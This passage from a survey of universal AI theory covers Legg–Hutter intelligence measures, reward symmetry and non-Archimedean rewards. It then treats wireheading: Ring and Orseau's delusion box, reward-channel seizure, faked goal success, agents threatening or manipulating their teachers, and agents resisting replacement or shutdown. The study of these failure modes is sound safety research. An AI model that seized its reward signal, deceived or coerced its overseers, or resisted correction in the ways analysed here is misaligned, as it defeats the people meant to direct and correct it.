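The theorem holds for rewards between −1 and 1 as well as for rewards between 0 and 1. The argument for negative rewards came from people who wanted to test intelligence in practice. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to turn the Legg–Hutter measure into a test that could score a person, an animal or a machine in limited time.

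When no reward is below 0, an agent's total can only grow with the length of the test, even if the agent acts at random. A high score may therefore reflect either skill or a long test. Dividing by the number of steps would normally solve this, but Legg and Hutter limit the total reward to 1, so the average over 1,000 steps is at most 0.001, and it tends to 0 for every agent as the test gets longer. Capped rewards also tend to run out early, which favors agents that act hastily.

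One of their examples shows how hard it is to interpret a nonnegative score. A ball appears at random in one of three cells, and pressing the matching button earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on, whether or not earlier presses matched. A robot that always presses the first button has an expected total of 1/3, as does one that presses buttons at random, but you can't tell from the score alone that 1/3 is the chance level.

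Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead allow each reward to lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and do not bound the total. They call an environment balanced if a random agent's expected total in it is 0, which excludes environments that give high or low rewards to every agent. They also require that the agent's actions can always affect its rewards within a set number of steps, since an environment that gives the same rewards whatever the agent does cannot separate good agents from bad ones.

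In a balanced version of the game, a white and a black ball appear in two of the three cells. Pressing the button at the white ball earns 1, the button at the black ball earns −1, and the remaining button earns 0. Across the four equally likely arrangements, the white ball is in the first cell twice and the black ball is never there. A robot that always presses the first button therefore averages 1/2. Always pressing the second button, or always pressing the third, averages −1/4, and pressing at random averages 0. An agent that learned to press the button at the white ball would average 1.

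Negative rewards need not involve actual punishment, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note is considered unethical for living subjects. An ape could receive nothing for a reward below −1/3, one piece of fruit for a reward from −1/3 to 1/3, and two pieces for a reward above 1/3.

The prototype test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* uses the same baseline. It generates environments as random programs with rewards from −100 to 100, and the first bit of each program determines whether its rewards change sign. Random agents therefore score 0 on average. Running each program once with each setting of the bit also reduced noise in the estimates, by an amount that varied between agents.

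### A measure that treats reward and punishment alike

When rewards range from 0 to 1, replacing each reward $r$ with $1 - r$ reverses the scale. Leike and Hutter use this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) to argue that scoring very low on the Legg–Hutter measure is as hard as scoring very high. The agent that minimizes expected reward, which they call AIXI's twin sister, gets the lowest score. With a suitably symmetric prior, a random policy scores 1/2.

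Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, center the reward range at 0. They draw rewards from a finite set of rational numbers between −1 and 1 that contains $-r$ whenever it contains $r$. They consider only computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward is well defined and lies between −1 and 1.

Write $\bar{s}$ for a history $s$ with the sign of every reward reversed. The dual of an agent $\pi$ and the dual of an environment $\mu$ are

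$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid \bar{s}), \qquad \bar{\mu}(o, r \mid s) = \mu(o, -r \mid \bar{s}).$$

The dual agent acts as the original would if the sign of every reward it received were flipped. If the original repeats an action after a reward and abandons it after a punishment, the dual does the reverse. The dual environment is the original with the sign of every reward flipped. Replacing both the agent and the environment with their duals leaves the probability of each history unchanged but flips the sign of its rewards, so $V^{\bar{\pi}}_{\bar{\mu}} = -V^{\pi}_{\mu}$.

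The symmetry theorem needs a condition on the universal computer that determines the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Every environment must be exactly as complex as its dual, or $K(\mu) = K(\bar{\mu})$. An arbitrary computer may fail this test, but Alexander and Hutter show how to convert any computer into one that passes, given a suitable way of encoding histories. Each program must begin with the keyword POS or NEG. After POS it runs as before, and after NEG the computer reverses the signs of the rewards in both the program's input and its output. A program for an environment then becomes an equally long program for the dual when the keyword changes. With such a computer, every agent satisfies

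$$\Upsilon(\bar{\pi}) = -\Upsilon(\pi).$$

The proof pairs each environment with a dual of the same weight. The reward $\bar{\pi}$ gets in the dual is the negative of the reward $\pi$ gets in the original. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0.

A made-up example illustrates the cancellation. In environment $\mu$, action A gives a reward of 0.4 and action B gives −0.4, and the agent acts twice. The dual environment reverses these rewards. The learner starts with A, repeats it after a reward and switches to B after a punishment.

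| Agent | Total in $\mu$ | Total in the dual | Sum with weights 1/8 and 1/8 | Sum with weights 1/8 and 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Learner | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dual of the learner | 0 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

With equal weights, an agent that blindly repeats itself scores zero, and the learner and its dual have opposite scores. With unequal weights, an agent that ignores its rewards gets a positive score because the computer happens to give more weight to the environment that suits it.

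Alexander and Hutter argue informally that a measure should be symmetric. They consider an agent that flips a coin at the start and then acts either as $\pi$ or as its dual throughout. Exchanging heads and tails should not change the agent's score, but it also turns the agent into its own dual, so the score should be 0. The score should also be the average of the scores of $\pi$ and its dual, so those two scores must be opposite.

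In the formal framework, an agent cannot flip a coin once and remember the result. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* instead constructs an agent whose action probabilities match those of an agent that could. The paper uses this construction to prove that if a measure gives 0 to every agent that is its own dual, it gives each agent and its dual opposite scores.

Some people would not call the dual of a brilliant agent stupid, since it resembles a student who must know the answers to get every question on a true-or-false test wrong. Alexander and Hutter accept both readings, using the signed score to measure performance and its absolute value to measure the ability to drive total reward to either extreme. A user who knew that an agent's score was negative could reverse its rewards and benefit from its skill. But finding the sign may be impossible. For some symmetric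 computers, no algorithm can determine it from the agent's definition, and whether any symmetric computer allows this is unknown.

Both $r \mapsto -r$ and $r \mapsto r - 1$ turn the interval from 0 to 1 into the interval from −1 to 0, but only the second preserves the order of the rewards. Subtracting 1 doesn't affect the choices of AIμ, but it can change those of AIXI, because AIXI assigns 0 to a future without further percepts, and 0 is the best possible reward on the new scale.

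### Orderings that real numbers cannot represent

All these scales, with or without punishment, consist of real numbers. In *The Archimedean trap* (2020), Samuel Alexander argues that this excludes some tasks. The title refers to the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which is that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any given number. A scale that rises by at least some fixed positive amount $r$ at every step therefore eventually passes every real number.

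Alexander considers collections in which some things are significantly less than others, written $x \ll y$. A collection is Archimedean if, for every endless sequence $x_0 \ll x_1 \ll x_2 \ll \dots$ and every member $y$, some $x_i$ satisfies $y \ll x_i$. A function $f$ measures the collection accurately if, for some fixed $r > 0$, $x \ll y$ holds exactly when $f(x) \le f(y) - r$. He proves that no real-valued function accurately measures a collection that is not Archimedean. Such a collection has an endless sequence that never gets significantly above some member $y$, so the sequence's values would have to rise by at least $r$ at every step and still stay below $f(y) + r$.

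One of his examples is a surgical robot with an imagined endless series of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient. If the penalty for death is 1,000 points and each procedure loses at least one point more than the last, the thousandth procedure loses at least as many points as death. A larger penalty for death only makes this happen later in the series.

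Alexander also gives a mathematical example for readers who doubt that medical harms have this structure. It starts with the standard axioms of arithmetic and forms each new theory by adding the statement that the previous one is consistent. A further theory, which adds the consistency of all of these together, is significantly stronger than every theory in the series. An agent whose task is to write strong theories therefore cannot receive accurate real-valued rewards. Alexander concedes that this task is contrived, but argues that a generally intelligent agent should at least be able to attempt it.

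Alexander works hardest to answer the objection that a very large finite reward could stand in for an infinite one. In his counterexample, a red button always gives a reward of 1, while a blue button gives an infinite reward on every press whose number is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and nothing otherwise. Replacing the infinite reward with 1,000,000 works at first. But after press 1,048,576, the next reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, so the blue button yields less than 1 per press and the agent switches to red. The reward could grow with the gaps, but Alexander objects that the designer would then be writing the right answer into the reward, which is feasible only in environments simple enough to understand completely.

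The theorem is sound, but its conclusion depends on requiring a fixed gap $r$. Without that gap, real numbers between 0 and 1 can preserve the order. The procedures could have penalties of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with death at 1. The difference between the thousandth procedure and the next is then about a millionth, so the agent would hardly bother to avoid the worse one. Alexander describes this as a general law of diminishing returns, and a bounded utility causes the same flattening. AIXI's convention is stricter than the one he criticizes. Between 0 and 1, a fixed gap of 0.01 leaves room for only 101 levels, so even an ordinary unlimited scale, such as the number of digits of π, has no accurate measure.

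Similar doubts apply to measuring intelligence. In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen (2024) generalize the symmetry result and find agents that all score 0 in one version of the Legg–Hutter measure, although some outperform others in a certain sense. The paradox disappears when the scores are hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small quantities.

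Alexander proposes two remedies for rewards. One is preference-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives comparisons between actions or sequences of actions instead of numbers. The other is a richer number system. The simplest he considers, formal Laurent series, adds several orders of infinite and infinitesimal numbers. It would handle the surgical robot but fails for the strength of theories. The hyperreals avoid that failure, but constructing them relies on an object that nobody can exhibit concretely. He finds the surreal numbers, a still larger system, the most promising, but hesitates to call them practical.

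Infinite rewards would also be a problem for AIXI's mixture, which would give positive weight to environments that contain them. Any positive chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite one, so the agent would choose its actions by their prospects of infinite reward and use finite rewards only to break ties.

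## Delusion boxes and control of the reward signal (2003–2017)

In the definition of AIXI, a reward counts the same however it was produced. A designer may intend a reward of 1 to mean that a parcel arrived undamaged, but the agent gains just as much if it gets the 1 by altering the sensor, taking over the device that sends the number, or threatening the person who chooses it. Reward-channel seizure means that an agent takes control of its reward signal.

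Many writers call this wireheading, after an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) describes how a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward center of its brain.

### Early warnings

In April 2002 Hutter recommended his report on AIXI to a mailing list and asked for discussion. The cryptographer Wei Dai replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers* (Dai 2002). He pointed out that in the model the agent's real goals are part of the environment's program, which has to judge the agent's decisions. Unless the judging part is as intelligent as the agent, the agent can exploit its weaknesses and collect rewards without achieving anything. Dai gave drug abusers as a human example. Assuming a sufficiently smart environment, he wrote, only moves the problem around.

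Legg and Hutter later kept the goal system outside the agent so that the agent could not reward itself. Dai's objection applies there too, because an agent that can act on its environment may be able to act on the part that computes the reward.

Dai wanted the agent itself to do the evaluation, with objectives that could refer to the environment's internal state as well as the information the agent receives. Otherwise, he argued, the theory could not explain why people care about things they will never see, such as events after their death. He expected this to be very difficult because there was little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs.

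Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was using AIXI as a test case by 2003. He argued that a selfish agent could appear to learn good behavior as long as its trainers could punish it, and that the failure would show only once the agent became more capable than they were.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Structure of AI*, criticized two features of AIXI's definition. AIXI treats itself as sealed off from the universe except for an input and an output channel, so it cannot model what would happen to its own thinking if it hit itself over the head with a hammer. It also has a reward channel "riveted to the input channel". He predicted that a real AIXI would commit suicide, and added, "If AIXI didn't commit suicide, it would kill you." He did not derive either prediction in the post. AlexMennen (2013), in an entry on the LessWrong wiki, cites another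 of Yudkowsky's posts for the argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so it would not do what its users tried to train it to do.

Hutter grants on pages 238 and 239 of his 2005 book that a sufficiently intelligent agent may increase its rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He calls this a general sociological problem that is not specific to AIXI, because any intelligence superior to humans can manipulate them.

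That is true of the ability to manipulate a teacher, but the motive depends on the agent's design. AIXI gains from manipulating its teacher whenever this brings more reward than doing the task. An agent that values something other than the teacher's approval gains only if the manipulation serves that goal.

Hutter also considers the case without manipulable humans, for instance where the reward serves a survival function. He writes that AIXI may then hack directly into its reward feedback, but he expects it to resist the temptation because hacking is unlikely to increase its long-term survival. He compares this to how most people avoid hard drugs because of their catastrophic long-term consequences.

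### Hutter's reply and the value formula

The value formula has no separate term for survival. In Hutter's 2003 exposition, the lifetime of $m$ steps is a constant that no action can lengthen, so survival matters to the agent only because it stops receiving rewards when it stops receiving percepts.

Suppose an agent earns an average reward of 0.5 per step by honest work, with no risk that its percepts will stop. If it seizes the reward channel, it gets 1 per step. In one version, each step after the seizure carries a 1% chance that the percepts stop for good. In another version, seizure adds no such risk.

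| Steps to go | Honest work | Dangerous seizure | Safe seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 62.8 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 99.0 | 1,000 |

Hutter's reply is right about the dangerous version when the horizon is long. An agent with 1,000 steps to go would lose about 400 points by seizing the reward channel. With 100 steps to go, the higher reward outweighs the danger. Discounting also weakens the deterrent, because it has much the same effect as a short horizon.

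If the reward per step is constant, the expected total is that reward times the expected number of remaining percepts. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward for honest work. Seizing the reward signal, which gives a reward of 1 per step, therefore yields a higher expected total if it preserves more than a fraction $\bar r$ of the expected percepts. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, AIXI refrains only when seizure would reduce its expected remaining percepts by at least half, while at 0.95 a reduction of 5% is enough.

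The comparison with drugs holds only if seizing the reward signal damages the agent. Drugs harm the body, which reduces what the person can enjoy later. A high reward does no such harm to AIXI, because the reward does not affect how the agent computes its actions.

Hutter's own case, a reward with a survival function, shows the difference. Consider a robot whose reward is the reading on its battery gauge, which averages 0.7. The robot could rewire the gauge to show a full battery. Hutter has in mind the outcome where it then stops charging, the battery runs out and the rewards end. But if the robot keeps charging after rewiring the gauge, it gets a reward of 1 at every step with the same life expectancy. Its concern for survival therefore gives it a reason to keep charging but not to leave the gauge alone.

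### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau turned the informal warnings into a model. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, start from a general agent that differs from AIXI in having a replaceable utility function $u$, which scores histories, and a replaceable horizon function $w$, which weights future steps. The agent takes the action with the highest value, where

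$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao), \qquad v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha).$$

Here $h$ is a history of length $|h|$, $\rho$ represents the agent's beliefs about the environment, and $o$ is everything the agent receives in one step. The formula alternates averages and maxima as AIXI's does, but each history contributes its weighted utility instead of a reward. AIXI is the special case in which $\rho$ is the universal mixture and $u(h)$ is the latest reward.

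The environment has two parts. An inner environment contains the world proper and produces an output $o^e_t$ at each step. Before this output reaches the agent, it passes through the delusion box, a function $d$ that turns it into what the agent actually receives:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent writes the program for this function. Each of its actions is a pair $\langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ is the program for the box and $a^e_t$ is the action that affects the inner environment. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment cannot access the program.

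Suppose a delivery robot has just crushed a parcel, so the inner environment sends a picture of the damage with a reward of 0. If the robot has programmed the delusion box to replace only the reward, it receives the same picture with a reward of 1. It could also have programmed the box to replace the picture.

Ring and Orseau intend the box as an abstraction of any shortcut by which an agent might control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that pays out its reward. They consider it likely that an intelligent agent in the real world would find one. They ask what four agents would do with the box:

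| Agent | Utility | Steps that count | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | All of the next $m$ steps, equally | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its inputs show that the goal is reached, otherwise 0 | All, each with half the weight of the one before | Displays the goal as reached |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest input correctly, otherwise 0 | All of the next $m$ steps, equally | Displays a sequence that is easy to predict |
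| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | Only the one $m$ steps ahead | Mostly leaves it alone |

### When the reward-seeking agent uses the box

Ring and Orseau claim in Statement 1 that the reward-seeking agent will use the box to maximize its utility. The agent may not be sure the box exists, so the argument compares two choices under uncertainty. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the environment contains a delusion box, let $\bar r$ be its expected reward without using the box, and scale value so that the best possible future has value 1.

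If the agent tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 at every step provided the box exists. If no box exists, it gets at least 0. Its value is therefore at least $P \cdot 1$. If it does not try, it gets $\bar r$ where the box exists and at most 1 where it does not, so its value is at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$. The agent uses the box at the latest when the lower limit for trying exceeds the upper limit for not trying:

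$$P > P\bar r + 1 - P \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(2 - \bar r) > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$ the threshold is 2/3. With $\bar r = 0$ it falls to 1/2, and with $\bar r = 0.95$ it rises to about 0.95, because an agent that already receives almost the maximum reward has little to gain.

The calculation does not depend on the maximum being 1. If rewards range from 0 to $M$, trying is worth at least $PM$ and not trying at most $P\bar r + (1-P)M$, and the condition becomes

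$$P > \frac{M}{2M - \bar r} = \frac{1}{2 - \bar r/M}.$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the ordinary reward to the maximum. An agent that earns 50 out of 100 has the same threshold of 2/3 as one that earns 0.5 out of 1. A higher maximum with the same ordinary reward makes the box more attractive. If $M$ is 10 and $\bar r$ is still 0.5, the threshold drops to about 0.51.

The agent must switch by the time $P$ reaches the threshold, but it may switch much earlier. The threshold is derived by assuming that an agent that tries the box loses all its reward if there is no box, which is rarely realistic. Suppose an agent with 1,000 steps to go earns 0.5 per step and can find out whether a box exists by giving up its reward for 10 steps. Without the search, it expects 500. With the search, it expects 990 if the box exists and 495 if it does not. Searching gives a higher expected reward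 when $P$ exceeds 5/495, or about 1%.

Ring and Orseau's argument that an agent will use a delusion box it suspects exists depends on an assumption they put in a footnote. The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts, and they assume that it has already explored enough to make $P$ as high as the argument requires. AIXI does not always explore that much. If it never happened to try the box and gave it a tiny probability, it would leave the box alone. Ring and Orseau therefore present their results as statements with arguments rather than as theorems, although they give proofs where they can.

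They also note that a Gödel machine would use the box. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The proof requirement does not help when the shortcut scores well under the utility function itself. Dai had made a similar point in October 2004, which Yudkowsky (2004) quotes and answers in *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*. Dai wrote that the machine's utility function could be defined carelessly, and he called this a problem inherited from AIXI. Yudkowsky replied that this was, in a nutshell, the entire problem of Friendly AI, his term for AI that is reliably good for people.

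### Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents

The other agents receive no reward, so the box cannot simply hand them one. Statement 2 is that the goal-seeking agent will use it all the same, because the agent judges success only by what it receives. Let $n$ be the smallest number of inputs that would show the goal as reached, and let $l$ be the number of actions needed to reach it without the box. Because each later step counts half as much, faking success is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-n}$ and real success at most $2^{-l}$. The agent uses the box no later than when

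$$P > 2^{\,n-l}.$$

Suppose the goal is to see a finished bridge. Building the bridge takes 20 steps, and the box can display a fake one at the next step. The threshold is then $2^{-19}$, or about 1 in 524,000. If displaying the fake takes as long as building the bridge, the threshold is 1 and the argument gives the agent no reason to use the box.

The threshold is low because earlier success counts for more. If success counted equally at any time within the horizon, an agent that was sure it could build the bridge would gain nothing by faking it, but the box would still attract an agent that might fail at the real task.

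The argument for Statement 3 uses a bound on the number of errors the prediction-seeking agent can make. Suppose each input is a single bit and the agent always predicts the bit that its beliefs favor. A wrong prediction then eliminates at least half of the total weight of the remaining environments. Since the true environment $q$ always remains, the agent can make at most $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors.

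The environments that contain a delusion box together have more weight than the true environment alone, so the agent should need fewer errors to become convinced that a box exists than to learn how the world around it works. If the true environment has weight $2^{-100}$ and all environments with a box together have weight $2^{-20}$, the agent needs roughly 20 errors to become convinced of the box and 100 to learn the true environment. This estimate is loose because some of the errors may eliminate environments with a box too. Once the agent considers a box more likely than not, it programs the box to output a predictable sequence, such as an endless row of zeros, and avoids the remaining errors.

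Ring and Orseau compare use of the box with human drug use, and find that the agents differ. The reward-seeking agent changes only one number, its reward, and can still reason and receive information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must also replace the rest of their input, which blinds them to the real world. This is closer to what happens to people who use drugs.

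### The knowledge-seeking agent

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to eliminate as many environments as possible. Its utility, counted only at a single distant step, is $-\rho(h)$, the negative of the total weight of the environments consistent with the history. The agent does best with inputs it could not have predicted, so in many ways it is the opposite of the prediction-seeking agent.

An agent learns nothing from an input it has programmed itself. Suppose eight environments remain, each with weight 1/8. Each contains a delusion box and an inner part that prints a different three-bit sequence. If the agent lets the true output through for three steps, only one environment remains, and its utility is −1/8. If the agent sets the box to print three zeros, all eight environments remain consistent with what it receives, and its utility is −1. According to Statement 4, the optimal knowledge-seeking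 agent will not consistently use the box, because the box can never reduce the remaining weight below the total weight of all environments that contain a box.

The statement applies to an agent that already knows the true environment but still scores its histories by $\rho$. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They conclude that, of the four agents, only this one behaves as designed, and that it may be the best suited to artificial general intelligence.

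A knowledge-seeking agent can work as designed without being useful. It has no reward through which people could direct it to a task, and its utility function does not separate important knowledge from trivia. In Ring and Orseau's model, every environment is a deterministic program. Each bit of a random-looking sequence therefore counts as knowledge, because it eliminates the programs that would have printed the other bit, so the agent could spend its whole life watching noise.

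In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) compared three knowledge-seeking agents in a grid of tiles. Two of them sought high-entropy (hard to predict) inputs, as Ring and Orseau describe their agent doing. When the grid contained a source of noise, both stayed with it and stopped exploring. The third agent, which measured how much its beliefs changed, explored normally. In one grid without noise, the two entropy-seeking agents collected much more reward than the reward-maximizing agent, a result that Aslanides could not explain.

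### Agents that the environment can rewrite

So far the agents have nothing to lose by using the box, because nothing can harm them. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment executes whatever code it finds there. The agent's action now has three parts,

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\; a^e_t,\; c'_t \rangle,$$

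the program for the box, the action in the inner environment, and a proposal for the agent's own next code. The environment returns an input together with the code $c_t$ that will actually run next. An agent can die in this model, in the sense that different code may replace it and no longer pursue its goal.

Ring and Orseau define a survival agent for comparison. Its utility is 1 whenever its code is the original $c_0$ and 0 otherwise, and it weights future steps as the reward-seeking agent does. The agent has a reason to learn about its surroundings, because knowledge helps it avoid danger, but Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 5 that it will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and restores it at the next. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never chooses action 0 again,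 so it will not find out if the environment later changes and action 0 becomes harmless.

Statement 6, the main result of this half, is that under certain conditions the optimal reward-seeking agent and the optimal survival agent behave identically. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent knows the environment and that only two codes can ever run, the original and a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to output 0. They also assume that the agent can receive the true reward as ordinary information while the box shows a different number in the reward's place, so the agent loses no knowledge by using the box.

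| Code that ran at the last step | Box displays | Reward | Survival utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simpleton | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An optimal agent with its original code always sets the box to 1 and so always receives the maximum reward. If the reward is below 1, the simpleton must have replaced the original. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the agent has survived, so maximizing reward is equivalent to maximizing survival.

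The result depends heavily on the second row. If the box kept displaying 1 after the simpleton took over, the original agent would assign full reward to a future in which it no longer exists, and it would have no reason to prevent its replacement. The result also depends on the restriction to two codes, which excludes a replacement that keeps the box running but differs from the original in some other way. Ring and Orseau say only that their argument has a more general meaning, and that real reward-seeking agents with access to such a box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances".

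Hutter agrees with Ring and Orseau that survival matters to a reward-seeking agent, but they draw opposite conclusions. Hutter expects concern for survival to keep AIXI from seizing its reward. Under the conditions of Statement 6, seizing the reward neither shortens the agent's life nor hides information from it, so concern for survival gives it no reason to refrain. The agent seizes the reward and then devotes itself to staying alive.

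Seizing the reward signal also makes survival more valuable to the agent. Suppose a precaution raises its chance of surviving another 100 steps from 90% to 95%, and it gets no reward if it doesn't survive. If the agent receives 0.5 per step, the precaution adds 2.5 to its expected reward. After seizing the signal, it receives 1 per step, so the same precaution adds 5.

Ring and Orseau write that the goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state before it uses the box, and they mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating with the environment as possible precautions. People who would repair the sensor or switch the agent off are an obvious threat to any such plan, though Statement 6 does not mention them. Michael Cohen and colleagues later developed the threat from people into an argument about advanced agents.

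The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice. They need information about the world to stay alive, but using the box means giving up that information. For the prediction-seeking agent, even learning about dangers lowers its utility, since learning involves prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent might first find a safe place and then use the box, or it might pursue its goal in the real world unless that is too dangerous.

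Ring and Orseau state (Statement 7) that the knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. They explain this with a simpler agent that earns 1 whenever its input differs from its prediction. It has to survive to be surprised, but survival doesn't guarantee surprises, so it must also keep interacting with the world. Like the other agents, it still has a reason to prevent changes to its code.

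### A demonstration in a web browser

Before 2016 these arguments rested on thought experiments. Aslanides wrote AIXIjs for a master's thesis at the Australian National University, and it became more widely known in 2017. It lets users watch small versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser, and one of its demonstrations concerns wireheading.

The agent in the demonstration is AIξ, which learns like AIXI but mixes over a limited set of environments instead of all programs. It moves through a grid with walls, looking for a tile that dispenses reward. The grid also contains a blue "self-modification" tile. After the agent steps on it, every percept carries the maximum reward, whatever the agent does.

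The agent could plan six steps ahead. At first it explored the grid as usual. Once it came within six steps of the blue tile, it stopped looking for the dispenser and went straight to the tile. After that, all actions were equally rewarding, so it had no incentive to do anything useful.

The agent headed for the tile before it had ever stepped on it, so its model must already have predicted the tile's effect. The demonstration therefore confirms how such an agent acts once it expects a shortcut to work. It does not test whether an agent would discover the shortcut without help, which Ring and Orseau assume.

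The short horizon also matters. Suppose an agent is on a dispenser that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step, but could reach the blue tile on the fourth step and receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step after that. Over six steps, the expected total reward is 4.5 for staying and 2 for going. Over 100 steps, it is 75 for staying and 96 for going. A longer horizon therefore makes the agent more likely to leave honest work, provided that the tile does not shorten its life. In the table on Hutter's reply, a longer horizon had the opposite effect because seizure was dangerous.

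### Learning that actions control rewards

In the demonstration and in most of this literature, the agent remains outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. Nothing in the game can overwrite the player's policy. Yudkowsky illustrated this feature with the hammer.

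A later model by Orseau and Ring goes furthest in removing the separation between agent and environment. In its most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. They study a smaller change to AIXI that researchers had usually assumed would fail, though nobody had proved that it does.

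In this variant, called joint AIXI, the universal mixture predicts actions and percepts as one sequence, as if the same laws produced both. Each hypothesis therefore gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. A hypothesis that predicts the actions well can keep a large weight even if it predicts rewards badly.

In the test environment, the action is 0 or 1, there is no observation, and the reward equals the action. The agent therefore controls its reward completely, as if it had a delusion box that worked from the start. A person would notice the pattern after a few steps.

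Ordinary AIXI also learns it quickly. The environment has a fixed positive weight in the mixture. If that weight is $2^{-10}$, the product of the probabilities that AIXI assigns to the correct rewards is at least $2^{-10}$, however long the history. AIXI can therefore give the correct reward a probability of 1/2 or less on at most 10 steps.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI has no such guarantee. For some sequence of actions, the product of these probabilities tends to 0, and the agent's beliefs never settle on the rule that its action determines its reward. The proof adapts an earlier result on sequence prediction, in which the universal mixture does not learn to predict every second bit reliably, even though each of those bits copies the one before it.

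Solomonoff's rescaling, which makes the probabilities at each step add up to 1, partly fixes the problem. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this change the predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts keep coming. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

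Neither result settles what joint AIXI would do. The harmful sequence of actions is a worst case, chosen as if by an adversary, and no program can generate it. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. Their theorems concern what an agent can learn about its control over its inputs. They do not prove that an embedded AIXI would seize its reward channel or, as Yudkowsky predicted, destroy itself.

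## Utility functions in place of the reward signal (2011–2014)

An agent that values only its reward has a reason to take control of the reward signal. Between 2011 and 2014, several researchers tried to remove that reason by dropping the reward from the percept and giving the agent a utility function. Depending on the proposal, the function takes as input the history, a learned model of the environment, or the programs in AIXI's mixture.

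### Scoring whole histories

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. Designers use reward to signal the results they want, but a very capable agent can alter its environment to get the reward without those results, so it will often work against its designers.

In a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, Anja Heinisch, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, described an agent that gets a reward whenever a person called Bob presses a button. The agent can get Bob to press it by helping him, but also by threatening or deceiving him.

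Dewey's first alternative is an agent with a fixed utility function $u$, which assigns a number to every complete history up to the last step $m$:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<t}\,a_t)\; u(h).$$

The sum runs over the complete histories $h$ that could follow the action $a_t$, and $P$ is the agent's probability for each. AIXI corresponds to the special case where $u(h)$ is the sum of the rewards in $h$. If $u$ instead counts the parcels the agent has seen arrive, pressing Bob's button doesn't increase $u$, so the agent has no reason to threaten him to get it pressed.

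Dewey concedes that this form is too general to predict anything about behavior, because every agent fits it. For example, an agent that always turns left maximizes the function that gives 1 to histories in which every action is "left" and 0 to all others.

Heinisch put a utility function directly into AIXI's formula and kept the universal mixture $\xi$:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m} u(h_{1:m})\;\xi(o_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}\,a_{t:m}).$$

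She calls this strictly harder than specifying rewards, because the designer has to know the function in advance, while Bob can decide about each press when the time comes. She also calls it strictly safer. That is true of the best available function, since any sum of rewards is itself a function of the history, but a carelessly written function is no safer than carelessly chosen rewards.

Her version has finite expected utilities even if $u$ has no upper limit, because finitely many possible percepts and a finite horizon allow only finitely many histories, so the sum has finitely many terms. De Blanc's theorem about diverging utilities concerns infinite percept sequences. To allow infinitely many possible percepts, Heinisch suggests expressing utility in Levi-Civita numbers, an extension of the real numbers that includes infinite values and that a computer can approximate. She keeps the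 finite horizon, though she considers it very problematic.

### Learning which utility function is right

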